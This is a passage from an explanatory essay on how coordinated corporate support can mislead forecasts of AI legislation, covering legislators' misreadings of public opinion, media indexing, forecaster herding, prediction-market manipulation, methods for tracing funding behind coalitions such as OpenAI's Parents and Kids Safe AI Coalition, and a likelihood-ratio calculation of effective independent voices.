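These errors matter to a forecast because legislators act on what they believe about voters. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen phone calls, or a single local poll, changed how legislators voted. Corporate agreement can therefore raise a bill's chances by giving members a wrong idea of public opinion, even if the companies have persuaded no voters. The advantage may disappear if members see a good local poll.

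### Legislators and public opinion on AI

No published study seems to have compared what lawmakers think their voters want on AI with what those voters say. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have surveyed the public, AI experts and business leaders more often than political elites. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of state AI bills between 2019 and 2022, surveyed state legislators, but about their own attitudes.

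A legislator who took the technology firms' united lobbying for a moratorium as a sign of what voters wanted would have been badly wrong. In a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65 per cent thought government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found in 2025 that majorities in both parties favoured five regulatory proposals then before Congress, even though people were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that large majorities of both parties in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts supported a federal AI agency.

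Polls can mislead a legislator too, especially when a campaign pays for them. In June 2026 the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026) published a survey of constituents of Jay Obernolte, co-author of the draft preemption bill. The group reported that 56 per cent opposed his efforts to "weaken" California's laws on catastrophic risk. Supporters of the draft would say it replaces those laws with a national standard, and a question worded that way might well have produced a different number. Only 43 per cent said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who supported weakening the laws. That figure matters more to a member of Congress, but it is easy to tell a pollster that one issue will change your vote.

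The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of House and Senate staff polled preferred a "reasonable combination" of federal and state AI rules to a single federal mandate. Few people reject an option described as reasonable, so the result is weak evidence of how aides would advise on a particular bill. Still, it suggests that the industry's push for preemption had not settled the matter among staff.

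Staff may depend on companies more for facts than for a sense of public opinion. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes offices that rely on industry briefings and fellows to understand the technology, while state legislators alone introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026. If several companies brief the same office and all say that a testing rule is unworkable, its aides may have no one independent to ask. Legislators also respond to stories. In a field experiment published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy on behalf of a think tank, and found that legislators engaged with a story about AI at least as much as with expert information.

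### Voters and elite cues

Most voters will never read an AI bill, and many judge a policy by who supports it. An *elite cue* is the known position of a prominent person or organisation, which people use as a shortcut to form their own opinion. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) gives the best-known account of how such cues shape opinion. People who follow politics closely hear more of what politicians and experts argue. People accept messages that seem to fit their values and reject others if they know enough to notice the conflict. They answer polls from whatever considerations come to mind at the time.

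On Zaller's account, when leaders across the political spectrum agree, the most attentive citizens support the shared position most strongly, and when leaders divide, these citizens divide most sharply, each following their own side. Agreement among companies is not agreement across the political spectrum, so a united industry would move public opinion mainly when politicians whom voters trust repeat its arguments. In 2025, prominent Republicans were on both sides of the moratorium.

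An industry's position is sometimes a very useful cue for voters. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing and complicated proposals to reform car insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls and published the results in 1994. Voters who knew few details of the proposals but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like voters who knew the details. Voters who knew neither often chose differently. Knowing the industry's position helped because voters had a fair idea of how its interests differed from their own, so they did not have to decide whether the insurers' arguments were correct.

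This shortcut depends on knowing who is speaking. An advertisement that features a manufacturer without mentioning Meta's funding removes the cue for viewers who would have used it, and may replace it with one they trust more. Hiding the sponsor may have less effect than the ad's designers hope, though. In survey experiments published in 2019, the political scientist Andreas Dür varied both the arguments people read and the interest group making them, and the arguments moved opinion more than the group's name did.

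Lupia's and Dür's findings are compatible. Dür's participants could judge a short argument directly, while the Californians faced five long proposals and an expensive campaign. Most AI bills are more like the Californian case. People may respond to an argument about one provision if they read it, but those who see only a headline about a 270-page draft will probably look for a name they recognise.

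Most evidence about AI comes from surveys, not experiments that vary the cue. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) describes public support as high but conditional. Support tends to rise when people learn of a specific risk, such as surveillance or discrimination in automated decisions, and it depends on how a proposal is framed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) predicts that people who trust AI companies will be less willing to regulate them, because researchers found that pattern in the fuel industry. If that holds for AI, a list of well-known companies would attract some voters and put off others, and its overall effect would depend on how many people trust the companies.

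The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested a passage by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that calls developing AI a moral obligation. Among American voters, 32 per cent agreed with the passage and 31 per cent disagreed. The institute concluded that endorsing such a statement would be politically dangerous. The other 37 per cent may have been undecided, however, and undecided voters are the people a cue is most likely to influence. Agreement with one sweeping statement is also a poor measure of support for any bill.

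### Journalists and the range of official opinion

In 1990 the political scientist Lance Bennett proposed that journalists "index" their coverage, letting the range of opinion among officials determine the range of opinion in the news. He tested the idea on *New York Times* coverage of US aid to the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. The paper quoted more critics while Congress was resisting the aid and fewer when that resistance faded, although polls showed that most Americans still opposed the aid.

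Journalists sensibly focus on disagreements among officials, because officials decide what happens and readers can learn from their disputes what might change. But this habit lets corporate agreement affect the news even if no company speaks to a reporter. If lobbying persuades the leaders of both parties that some kind of preemption is inevitable, reporters will tend to cover how long it should last and which state laws should survive. Opponents who reject the whole idea will seem marginal, and a reader may conclude that the matter is settled. That reader has counted the same officials twice, once by noting their agreement and again by treating the coverage based on it as separate evidence.

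Indexing also suggests that a wider range of voices in stories about a bill may mean officials have begun to disagree, though anyone who follows the officials directly will usually know sooner. A narrow range is weak evidence that the public agrees or that there are no good objections.

Technology news may lean on companies more directly. In a 2018 study for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen analysed 760 articles about AI in British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent centred on industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study came out four years before ChatGPT, when AI was largely a business story, and did not cover news about legislation. By 2026 AI news also includes lawsuits by state attorneys general, election campaigns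 and a bill to ban superintelligence, and reporters have many more potential sources.

A 2023 study of Canadian newspapers, *Freezing out* by Guillaume Dandurand, Fenwick McKelvey and Jonathan Roberge, suggests that the problem continued after 2018 in at least one country. They argue that reporters relied on a small circle of computer scientists and entrepreneurs, and that this kept disputes about AI out of public view. Neither study shows whom reporters quote today when they cover an AI bill in Congress. A forecaster following a particular bill could find out in an afternoon by listing everyone quoted in twenty stories and noting who employs or funds them.

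Journalists can misjudge the public for the same reason legislators do. In the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*, the political scientist Alexander Furnas reports that government officials, lobbyists and media figures all assume that public opinion is closer to their own than it is. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) found that over two-thirds of people in competitive states and districts want policy news to include reliable opinion data most or all of the time.

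Even a properly reported poll can be counted more than once. In October 2026, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) repeated a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters thought Congress and the administration were not taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new regulation. The post is one quoted sentence with a link to Reuters, so it and the Reuters report count as one poll.

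### Forecasters who read one another

Forecasters who look at other forecasts before making their own usually improve, but the average of the group's forecasts can become less accurate. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2020 paper by Zhi Da and Xing Huang, found both effects when users of a website for predicting company earnings saw more of each other's predictions. In experiments on the site, hiding other people's predictions until users had made their own improved the average.

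In a hypothetical example, ten forecasters each estimate a bill's chances, and each typically errs by 10 points, independently of the others. Averaging their estimates divides the typical error by the square root of ten, to 3.2 points. All ten then read the same news story, which gives a figure that also typically errs by 10 points, and each moves to the midpoint between that figure and their own estimate.

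Each forecaster now has half of their own error and half of the story's. The two are independent, so they partly cancel:

individual error = √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points

Averaging the ten forecasts still shrinks the private errors, but it cannot shrink the error they all took from the story:

error of the average = √(5²/10 + 5²) ≈ 5.2 points

Each forecaster's error has fallen from 10 points to 7.1, but the error of the group's average has risen from 3.2 to 5.2. The ten forecasts are also more alike, so an outsider will probably trust the average more. If the story's figure came from a trade association's lobbyist, all ten forecasts now reflect the lobbyist's opinion.

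People also herd to protect their reputations, since an analyst who is wrong along with everyone else is in less trouble than one who is wrong alone. Jan Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that herding can occur without that incentive. They asked Swiss students factual questions and paid them for accuracy. When students could see other people's answers, their own answers converged over several rounds and they grew more confident, but the group's answer did not become more accurate.

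### How a small bet can move a market for weeks

A prediction market is supposed to correct such errors, because anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by betting against it. A "yes" share pays one unit if an event happens, so a price of 0.30 suggests a 30 per cent chance. But an interested party can buy shares to make an outcome look more likely.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long a purchase meant to move a prediction market's price would affect it. They used Manifold, where people bet with a play currency called Mana, which users could donate to charity at 100 Mana to the dollar during the experiment. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought "yes" shares in one group until each price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" shares in another until each price fell by 5, and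 left the third alone. Many of the markets concerned politics or the progress of AI.

The price on Manifold comes from a formula. An automated market maker holds a stock of yes shares and a stock of no shares, and

price of yes = no shares ÷ (no shares + yes shares)

If the market maker holds 100 yes shares and 100 no shares, the price of a yes share is 50 per cent. When a buyer spends 10.6 units on yes shares, the market maker creates 10.6 new shares of each kind, so it has 110.6 of each. It then gives the buyer enough yes shares to bring the product of its two holdings back to 10,000, which leaves it with about 90.4 yes shares. The new price is the no shares divided by the total, 110.6 ÷ 201, or 55 per cent. With 1,000 shares of each kind, the same move would cost 106 units, so a market with little money in it is cheap to move. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where a 5-point move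 would have cost more than 200 Mana, so none of their bets cost more than about two dollars at the charity rate.

The gap between the markets that had been pushed up and those that had been pushed down started at 10 points and narrowed to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after thirty days and 5.6 after sixty. Each group accounts for half the gap, so a typical market that had been moved by 5 points was still off by nearly 3 after two months. Other traders reversed a quarter of the change in the first week and very little over the next three weeks.

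Traders don't fully correct the price because they learn from it. Someone who would have said 50 per cent sees 55 and supposes that others know something, much as Carol did when she saw Ann and Bob endorse the policy. Rasooly and Rozzi's other results fit this explanation. Prices recovered better in markets with more traders and more activity, and when the same question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site that gave traders a second estimate. A follow-up using a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

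Most of these were small markets, with 27 traders on average when the bet was made. The experiment doesn't show that a company could keep the price inflated on a heavily traded Polymarket or Kalshi question, where the sums are far larger, or that the effect of a much bigger push would last. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their price changes lasted partly because the new prices still looked plausible. Markets on obscure bills are more likely to be small, so a forecaster should check how many people have traded and whether an independent forecast exists before giving the price much weight. A 3-point error matters far more for a bill with a 3 per cent chance of passing than for one at 50 per cent.

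### When a forecast changes the outcome

Forecasts can affect the events they describe. If a bill's supporters read that it will fail, they may stop lobbying for it, which may cause it to fail. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948.

Suppose ten groups favour a bill. With no lobbying it has a 10 per cent chance of passing, and each group that lobbies adds 2 points. Each group will lobby if it thinks the chance is at least 20 per cent, and not otherwise. If a trusted forecaster says 10 per cent, nobody lobbies and the chance is 10 per cent. If the forecaster says 30 per cent, all ten lobby and the chance is 30 per cent. Either forecast would be exactly right, so the forecaster's record of accuracy would not reveal that the forecast had affected the bill's chance of passing.

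Corporate agreement could start such a loop. For example, a trade association announces that a safety bill will not pass, reporters repeat it, forecasters lower their estimates, and donors move their money elsewhere. Each step is plausible, and some have evidence behind them. Pushing a market price affected what later traders were willing to pay. Rasooly and Rozzi also cite historians' evidence that American politicians used to bet on themselves to look more likely to win. This shows that the politicians believed in the effect, but not that it worked.

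The best experimental evidence on how people respond to forecasts comes from elections. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes reported that people shown a candidate's probability of winning were more certain of the result than people shown the candidate's projected share of the vote. In a game where voting cost money, participants voted less when the probability made the result look settled. Supporters of either candidate may stay at home when the race seems decided, so the forecast could hurt the favourite.

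Legislation might work the same way. When the AI moratorium looked as though it might pass in June 2025, its opponents had good reason to work harder, so the forecast may have helped to defeat it. Neil Chilson described senators saving face, which would be the opposite effect, but those senators were responding to a vote count, not a published probability. No study appears to have measured whether a forecast has ever changed a bill's fate, and the evidence from elections does not show which direction to expect. It is reasonable to worry that forecasts affect outcomes, but forecasters do not yet have reason to adjust their probabilities for it.

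Forecasters can still avoid adding to the problem by stating what their number assumes. In the example, a forecaster could say that the bill has a 10 per cent chance if its supporters give up and a 30 per cent chance if they all keep lobbying, so that neither figure is a reason for them to stop.

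## Finding out who is behind an apparent agreement

Anyone who sees a long list of names supporting a policy can usually find out in a day or two how the list came about. There are five steps: listing the signatories, looking for the people and money behind them, comparing the wording of their statements, comparing what each one says in public with what it lobbies for, and noting who is missing. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a California group, is a useful example because OpenAI's part in it surprised some of the coalition's members even though it was on the public record.

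In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on children's use of AI chatbots. The bill's sponsor, the child-advocacy nonprofit Common Sense Media, responded with a ballot initiative, and OpenAI filed a rival one. On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI had merged their initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The act would require companies to use age checks, give parents more control and ban advertising aimed at children. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote it. In March a coalition with nearly the same name as the act launched publicly with 14 member organisations. The San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, then reported that some of them had not known that OpenAI was funding the coalition.

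Several other outlets repeated the Standard's findings, including Gizmodo; Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*; and Zukas (2026), in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit*, a post on a VPN company's blog. Together with the Standard, they count as one independent source. OpenAI's filing with the state is a second.

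### Listing the signatories

A useful list has a row for each name, with the date it appeared and the exact text endorsed. According to Zukas, the coalition's public-relations firms asked groups in March to support "core policy principles". The Standard called these principles "vague but fairly uncontroversial", as quoted in Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. The coalition's members had not endorsed a bill, and a group could agree with every principle and still oppose the act.

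The next check is whether each signatory knows it signed and what it signed up to. Two of the coalition's 14 members resigned after learning of OpenAI's involvement, and a third first heard of it when the Standard called. The coalition's emails also named some state assembly members' offices as collaborators, but those members told the Standard they had not discussed any bill with the coalition. A dozen phone calls or emails to people on a list would turn up such problems.

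The signatories on a very long list may not exist. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms in the United States, asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. Nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake, according to an investigation by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in Arbel (2021). Two operations accounted for about nine in ten of the fakes. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million supporting repeal. A single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million opposing it, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

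The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021), although the campaign's organisers ignored warning signs and hid the industry's role. The investigation showed that the industry paid for a campaign that produced fraud and that the organisers wanted the support to look spontaneous, but it did not show that the companies ordered the fake comments. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign” That Spawned Millions Of Fake* notes that the commission repealed the rules despite concerns about the process. The comment totals were useless as a measure of opinion on either side, and a forecaster would have done better to ask how the five commissioners intended to vote.

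### Finding the money and the people

Signatories with no obvious interest in the subject are a good place to start looking for funding from an interested party. When AT&T wanted to merge with T-Mobile in 2011, the groups that wrote to the FCC in support included a homeless shelter in Louisiana, an employment agency for people with special needs in Michigan and the gay-rights organisation GLAAD. All were receiving grants from AT&T's foundation, and none disclosed this in its letter. GLAAD's president and six board members resigned after the press reported the connection. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) retells the episode from earlier research.

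Most of the useful records are free and online, but each has a gap:

| Record | What a reader can find in it | What is not in it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying reports | Who hired the lobbyists, what they paid, the subjects and bills, and which chambers or agencies the lobbyists contacted | Which side the client took, whom the lobbyists met and what they said |
| California lobbying reports | Who spent money on lobbying, how much, and on which bills | The client's position and the changes it asked for |
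| California campaign committee filings | The committee's sponsor, its donors and spending, and the owners of a company that sponsors it | What organisers told the groups they recruited |
| Federal election filings | Donors to super PACs (committees that can raise and spend without limit) and the firms those committees paid | The original source of money that reached a super PAC through a nonprofit |
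| Nonprofit tax returns | Officers, total income and grants above $5,000 | In most cases the names of donors, and anything from roughly the past year |

Nonprofits rarely have to name their donors, but a company's charitable foundation must list its grants, so it is easier to search that list for each signatory's name. That search misses gifts that the company makes directly or that its executives make personally. Foundations also list recipients by name and city, not by tax number, so organisations with similar names are easy to confuse.

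The state filing shows who is behind the coalition. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form on which a company discloses its owners in connection with a campaign committee, gives a committee name that begins "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI". The contact is a Sacramento law firm, and Ann O'Leary signed for OpenAI on 22 January, almost two months before the coalition's public debut. The $61 billion figure on the form appears to be the parent company's stake in the OpenAI subsidiary that filed it, and is unrelated to the committee's budget. The form does not give the amount OpenAI contributed. A pledged amount may not have been paid, so anyone who needs the actual sum can look for the committee's later contribution reports.

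According to Wikipedia, the coalition started after February, when its backers had put the ballot initiative on hold and turned to the legislature. But the committee already existed in January. Zukas reports that three OpenAI lawyers formed it on 8 January, and the same date appears on the filing. The committee probably came first, and the public coalition grew out of it.

Shared lawyers and lobbyists are weaker evidence than shared money. One law firm may handle campaign filings for dozens of unrelated committees, so a common address is only a reason to look further. The connection would be stronger evidence if the firm had also drafted the policy or recruited the signatories.

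### Was the coalition a front group?

OpenAI had supported the act openly. It had announced the measure jointly with Common Sense Media, and OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* says the company is proud to support it. The Standard objected to what the coalition told the people it wanted to recruit. Emails to child-safety groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense", as Zukas summarises the report, and OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer. By March that mention had gone too, and neither the coalition's homepage nor its membership page named the company.

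On the Standard's evidence, the coalition acted as a front group towards the organisations it approached and visitors to its website, because it did not clearly tell them who was paying. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate influence, looked at the site and called it astroturfing. The sponsor's name was in a public filing all along, which is a fair answer to a charge of breaking disclosure rules, but few people check state filings before answering an email about child safety. OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo's request for comment. It has since argued in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that groups should be honest about whom they represent and avoid tactics like astroturfing.

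The evidence about OpenAI's motive is much weaker. Gizmodo and Zukas both point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also has a leading role in a company that sells age verification, which the act would make more valuable. This gives Altman an interest in the act, but nobody has shown that it influenced the campaign. OpenAI had another reason to want the act, since Common Sense Media's own initiative might have been stricter.

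### Who pays for promotion

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes strict AI rules, is harder to trace. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helps fund it. OpenAI calls his donation personal and says it neither directs the network nor can see into its operations. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a text message from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, the network's advocacy arm. Leamer wrote that four entities fund the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the corporate funders "all have a say", although they deal with the network's leaders, not him.

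This shows that the head of a group believed, or at least wrote, that OpenAI was paying for it. It doesn't show that the company itself paid, because Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Election filings could settle whether the company gave to the super PAC, but not whether it gave to Build American AI, because a nonprofit of that kind can keep its donors private. A fair summary is that the company's president funds the network, a senior person in the network has described OpenAI as a backer, and the company denies any control.

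Reports in 2026 described paid influencers and an AI-written news site promoting positions on AI policy. In such cases, a contract, an invoice or an influencer's copy of the offer shows who paid and what they asked for. A shared consultant, a shared web address or a run of favourable articles shows only a connection, so the claim that a particular company ordered the content remains an inference. Software that detects AI-written text makes mistakes, and even a correct result does not identify the sponsor.

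### Comparing the wording

When one lobbyist drafts several groups' statements, traces often remain in the documents. In May 2019 the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group, examined nonprofits' written testimony in favour of a bailout for FirstEnergy Solutions, a bankrupt power company in Ohio. The files' metadata, which records who created a document, pointed to a lobbyist the company had hired. In 2014 the Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed comments that copied Florida Power and Light's lobbying materials word for word. The utility had given the branch $225,000. The state's regulator cited the comments when it cut its energy-efficiency goals by 90 per cent.

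Most borrowing is less obvious, but researchers can measure it. The usual method turns each document into a list of numbers, one for each word, with higher numbers for words that the document uses often and other documents seldom use. Suppose only three words matter, "patchwork", "liability" and "audit". A company's letter scores 3, 4 and 0, a nonprofit's scores 4, 3 and 0, and a second nonprofit's scores 0, 3 and 4. The similarity of two letters is

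similarity = sum of the products of matching scores ÷ (length of first list × length of second list)

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares, which is 5 for all three letters. For the company and the first nonprofit the sum is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, and 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. For the company and the second nonprofit it is 12 ÷ 25 = 0.48. A score of 1 means that two letters use the words in the same proportions, and 0 means that they have no words in common.

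Bertrand and colleagues studied comments on proposed federal regulations from 2003 to 2016, using a version of this method that also takes account of words that tend to occur together. They started with 1,397 large American companies and identified charitable foundations for 532 of them. They used the foundations' tax returns to work out which nonprofits had received money and when, then compared 16,008 comments from companies with 52,488 from nonprofits that had received grants.

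Nonprofits were more likely to comment on the same rule as a company soon after the company gave them money. A given company and nonprofit commented on the same rule in the same year in only 0.175 per cent of all possible combinations. If the company had given to the nonprofit that year or the year before, the figure was 0.133 percentage points higher, an increase of 76 per cent over the average. This estimate compares each pair with itself in other years, so the pattern isn't just a result of drug companies giving to health charities and both caring about health rules. In a still stricter version the increase was 46 per cent, and gifts made in the year after the comment had no such association. This timing is hard to explain by shared interests alone.

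The evidence that gifts change what nonprofits say is weaker. After a recent gift, the two comments were more alike by about 6 per cent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much such scores vary. The plausible range for this estimate is roughly zero to 13 per cent. Bertrand and colleagues also scored how negative each comment was, to check whether comments with similar wording expressed opposite opinions. They found no sign that they did, or that a gift brought the two comments closer in tone.

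Agencies seem to have paid attention. When a company's recent grantee had commented on a rule, the agency's published discussion of that rule was closer to the company's own comment by 0.16 standard deviations. Agencies that habitually name commenters also mentioned the company 33 per cent more often in these cases. These results did not change after controlling for the company's spending on lobbying the agency. But an agency may discuss an argument at length in order to reject it, so the study measures attention better than influence.

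Bertrand and colleagues describe two explanations. The company may in effect be buying the comment, or it may be funding a nonprofit that already agrees with it and could not otherwise afford to take part. Some of their case studies look like buying. After a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation, the American association of children's dentists went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". But these cases came to light because they were scandalous, so they cannot show which explanation is more common. Even if a company funds only nonprofits that already agree with it, an official counting independent opinions will hear more from those nonprofits than from others and may not know why.

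Not every corporate gift has a political purpose. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same foundations, estimated that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That is 2.5 times what companies' political action committees give to candidates, but nearly 94 per cent of the money has no detectable political aim. A gift is more telling when the recipient soon afterwards comments on an unfamiliar subject in the donor's own language. Neither paper tested AI policy, and the method misses gifts that companies make directly, so a nonprofit could rely on an AI company more than the company's foundation records suggest.

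Similar wording can also arise innocently. By 2026 anyone who followed AI policy had seen the word "patchwork", so its use in two letters is very weak evidence that they came from a common draft. An identical list of exceptions or the same mistake in a statistic is much stronger evidence. Wilkins reports that the coalition's proposals closely resembled those in the legislation OpenAI had endorsed, and readers can check this by comparing the two texts.

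### Comparing public positions with lobbying

A company can praise regulation in general while opposing each bill. Lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on but not the side it took, so a reader has to find its position elsewhere. In California, the best source is often the legislature's analysis of the bill, which normally lists the organisations that registered support or opposition. Letters to the governor are also useful when they become public.

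OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill on children and chatbots that Newsom vetoed in 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and three months later the company was co-sponsoring a measure on the same subject. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in its own name in support of Senate Bill 1119, a new bill on chatbots and children. The company may have changed its mind after public criticism and lawsuits, or it may have supported the later measures because they required less of it.

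A reader can choose between these readings by comparing the texts on the points that cost a company money, such as who can sue, who carries out audits and how large the penalties are. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objected that the ballot measure limited families' ability to sue and kept protections too narrow. If the final bill met those objections and OpenAI still supported it, that would be evidence of a real change.

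Accounts of a company's private lobbying from its opponents are useful leads. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws, says OpenAI worked to weaken California's AI safety law and its stricter predecessor, and persuaded New York's governor to bring that state's law closer to California's. Calvin took part in those negotiations and saw things outsiders did not, but he is also a committed opponent of OpenAI, which has subpoenaed him. Comparing successive drafts of each bill would show whether the changes he describes happened, though not who asked for them.

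### Noting who is missing

Before reading a coalition's member list, it helps to write down who ought to be on it. For a child-safety coalition, that would include the best-known child-safety groups. Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, was not in the OpenAI coalition. Its director, Josh Golin, had declined to join after discovering the company's role, Wilkins reports. On 17 March, the day of the coalition's public debut, EPIC announced that it and other child-safety and civil society groups were urging OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure. Someone who saw only the coalition's 14 names would not have known that much of the field was opposed.

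A group's absence from a letter is harder to interpret than its signature. The group may have refused to sign, or the organiser may never have asked it. It may lack the staff to read a bill, or be a charity wary of the legal limits on lobbying. It may also fear losing funding. The St. Louis branch of the NAACP lost its funding from Peabody Coal after criticising coal to the Environmental Protection Agency, and other nonprofits that depend on a single donor may have learned not to criticise their donor's industry. The practical solution is to ask two or three of the missing groups whether they saw the letter and why they did not sign.

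### Coalitions that want stricter rules

The same five steps apply to groups on the other side. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a commercial interest in the outcome, because rules that require what it already does would cost it less than they would cost its rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. Public First Action does not have to publish its donors. Outsiders know about this gift because Anthropic announced it, and there may be other large ones.

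Many of the research and advocacy groups that want stricter AI rules share a funder. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, distributes mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has supported a large share of the organisations working on catastrophic risks from AI. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. If eight groups that depend on this money endorse the same testing requirement, a reader should not count their endorsements as eight independent judgements. Most of these groups would probably say they held their views before the grants arrived, and for many that must be true, since the funder chose them for those views. But by choosing them, the funder helps determine which views have full-time staff promoting them in Washington.

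The letter that Demand Progress organised against the moratorium also needs checking for whether the signatories share funders, who wrote the text and which groups declined to sign. Many of the signatories work on subjects such as labour or civil rights and may have joined for their own reasons. If so, their agreement is more informative than the same number of signatures from groups that a single foundation supports.

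Supporters of these groups reply that open funding by a party with a view is not deception. Anthropic said how much it was giving and why, and Coefficient Giving publishes a database of its grants, so anyone can discount what the recipients say. This is a good reply, and it applies equally to OpenAI's signed letter on Senate Bill 1119 and TechNet's open request for a moratorium. But disclosure does not make the recipients independent of their funders, and an announcement in February does not reach every voter who sees an advertisement in October. Super PACs affiliated with Public First have names such as Defending Our Values, and those affiliated with Leading the Future have names such as Think Big. A viewer would have to look up either committee to learn that it had anything to do with AI.

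## Calculating how much an agreement should change a forecast

How much an agreement should change a forecast depends mainly on whether the companies would have shown the same agreement if the policy were going to fail. Suppose a trade association backs nearly every preemption bill. The probability that it would support the present one might be, say, 95 per cent if the bill were going to pass and 90 per cent if it were going to fail. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, so the association's support would raise a forecast of 10 per cent to about 10.5 per cent.

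If the companies would have signed whether or not the bill was going to pass, the ratio for each signature is exactly 1, and even forty signatures leave the forecast unchanged, because forty ratios of 1 multiply to 1. Often, though, a company is a little less likely to sign when a bill is doomed. Its lobbyists may have heard that the committee chair has lost interest, or it may not want to use up goodwill on a bill it expects to fail. Each signature is then some evidence that the bill will pass, and the forecaster has to work out how much of that evidence the other signatures repeat.

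### How many voices forty signatures are worth

Suppose a bill has a 10 per cent chance of passing, or odds of 1 to 9, before forty companies sign a letter supporting it. Each company had a 60 per cent chance of signing if the bill was going to pass and a 50 per cent chance if it was going to fail, so each signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Multiplying the forty ratios together gives about 1,470, which raises the odds to 1,470 to 9 and the forecast to above 99 per cent.

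The calculation overstates how much trust a letter from forty companies deserves because it treats the signatures as independent, much as the participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment took overlapping reports at face value. To correct it, the forecaster needs the *effective number of independent voices*, which is the number of independent statements that would carry as much information as the correlated ones.

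The formula comes from asking how much averaging reduces error. Suppose *n* people each make an estimate, and each estimate has an error with variance *s*² (the average squared error). Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Squaring the sum of the *n* errors produces *n* squares, each worth *s*² on average, and *n*(*n* − 1) products of two different people's errors, each worth *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

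variance of the average = (s² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of *s*² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

effective number of voices = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If *r* is 0.5, forty signatures count as 40 ÷ 20.5, or 1.95 voices. Raising 1.2 to the power 1.95 gives 1.43, so the odds become 1.43 to 9 and the forecast is about 14 per cent.

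| Correlation (*r*) | Voices in 40 signatures | Forecast, starting from 10% | Most voices a list of any length can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 99% | No limit |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 33% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 14% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 12% | 1.1 |

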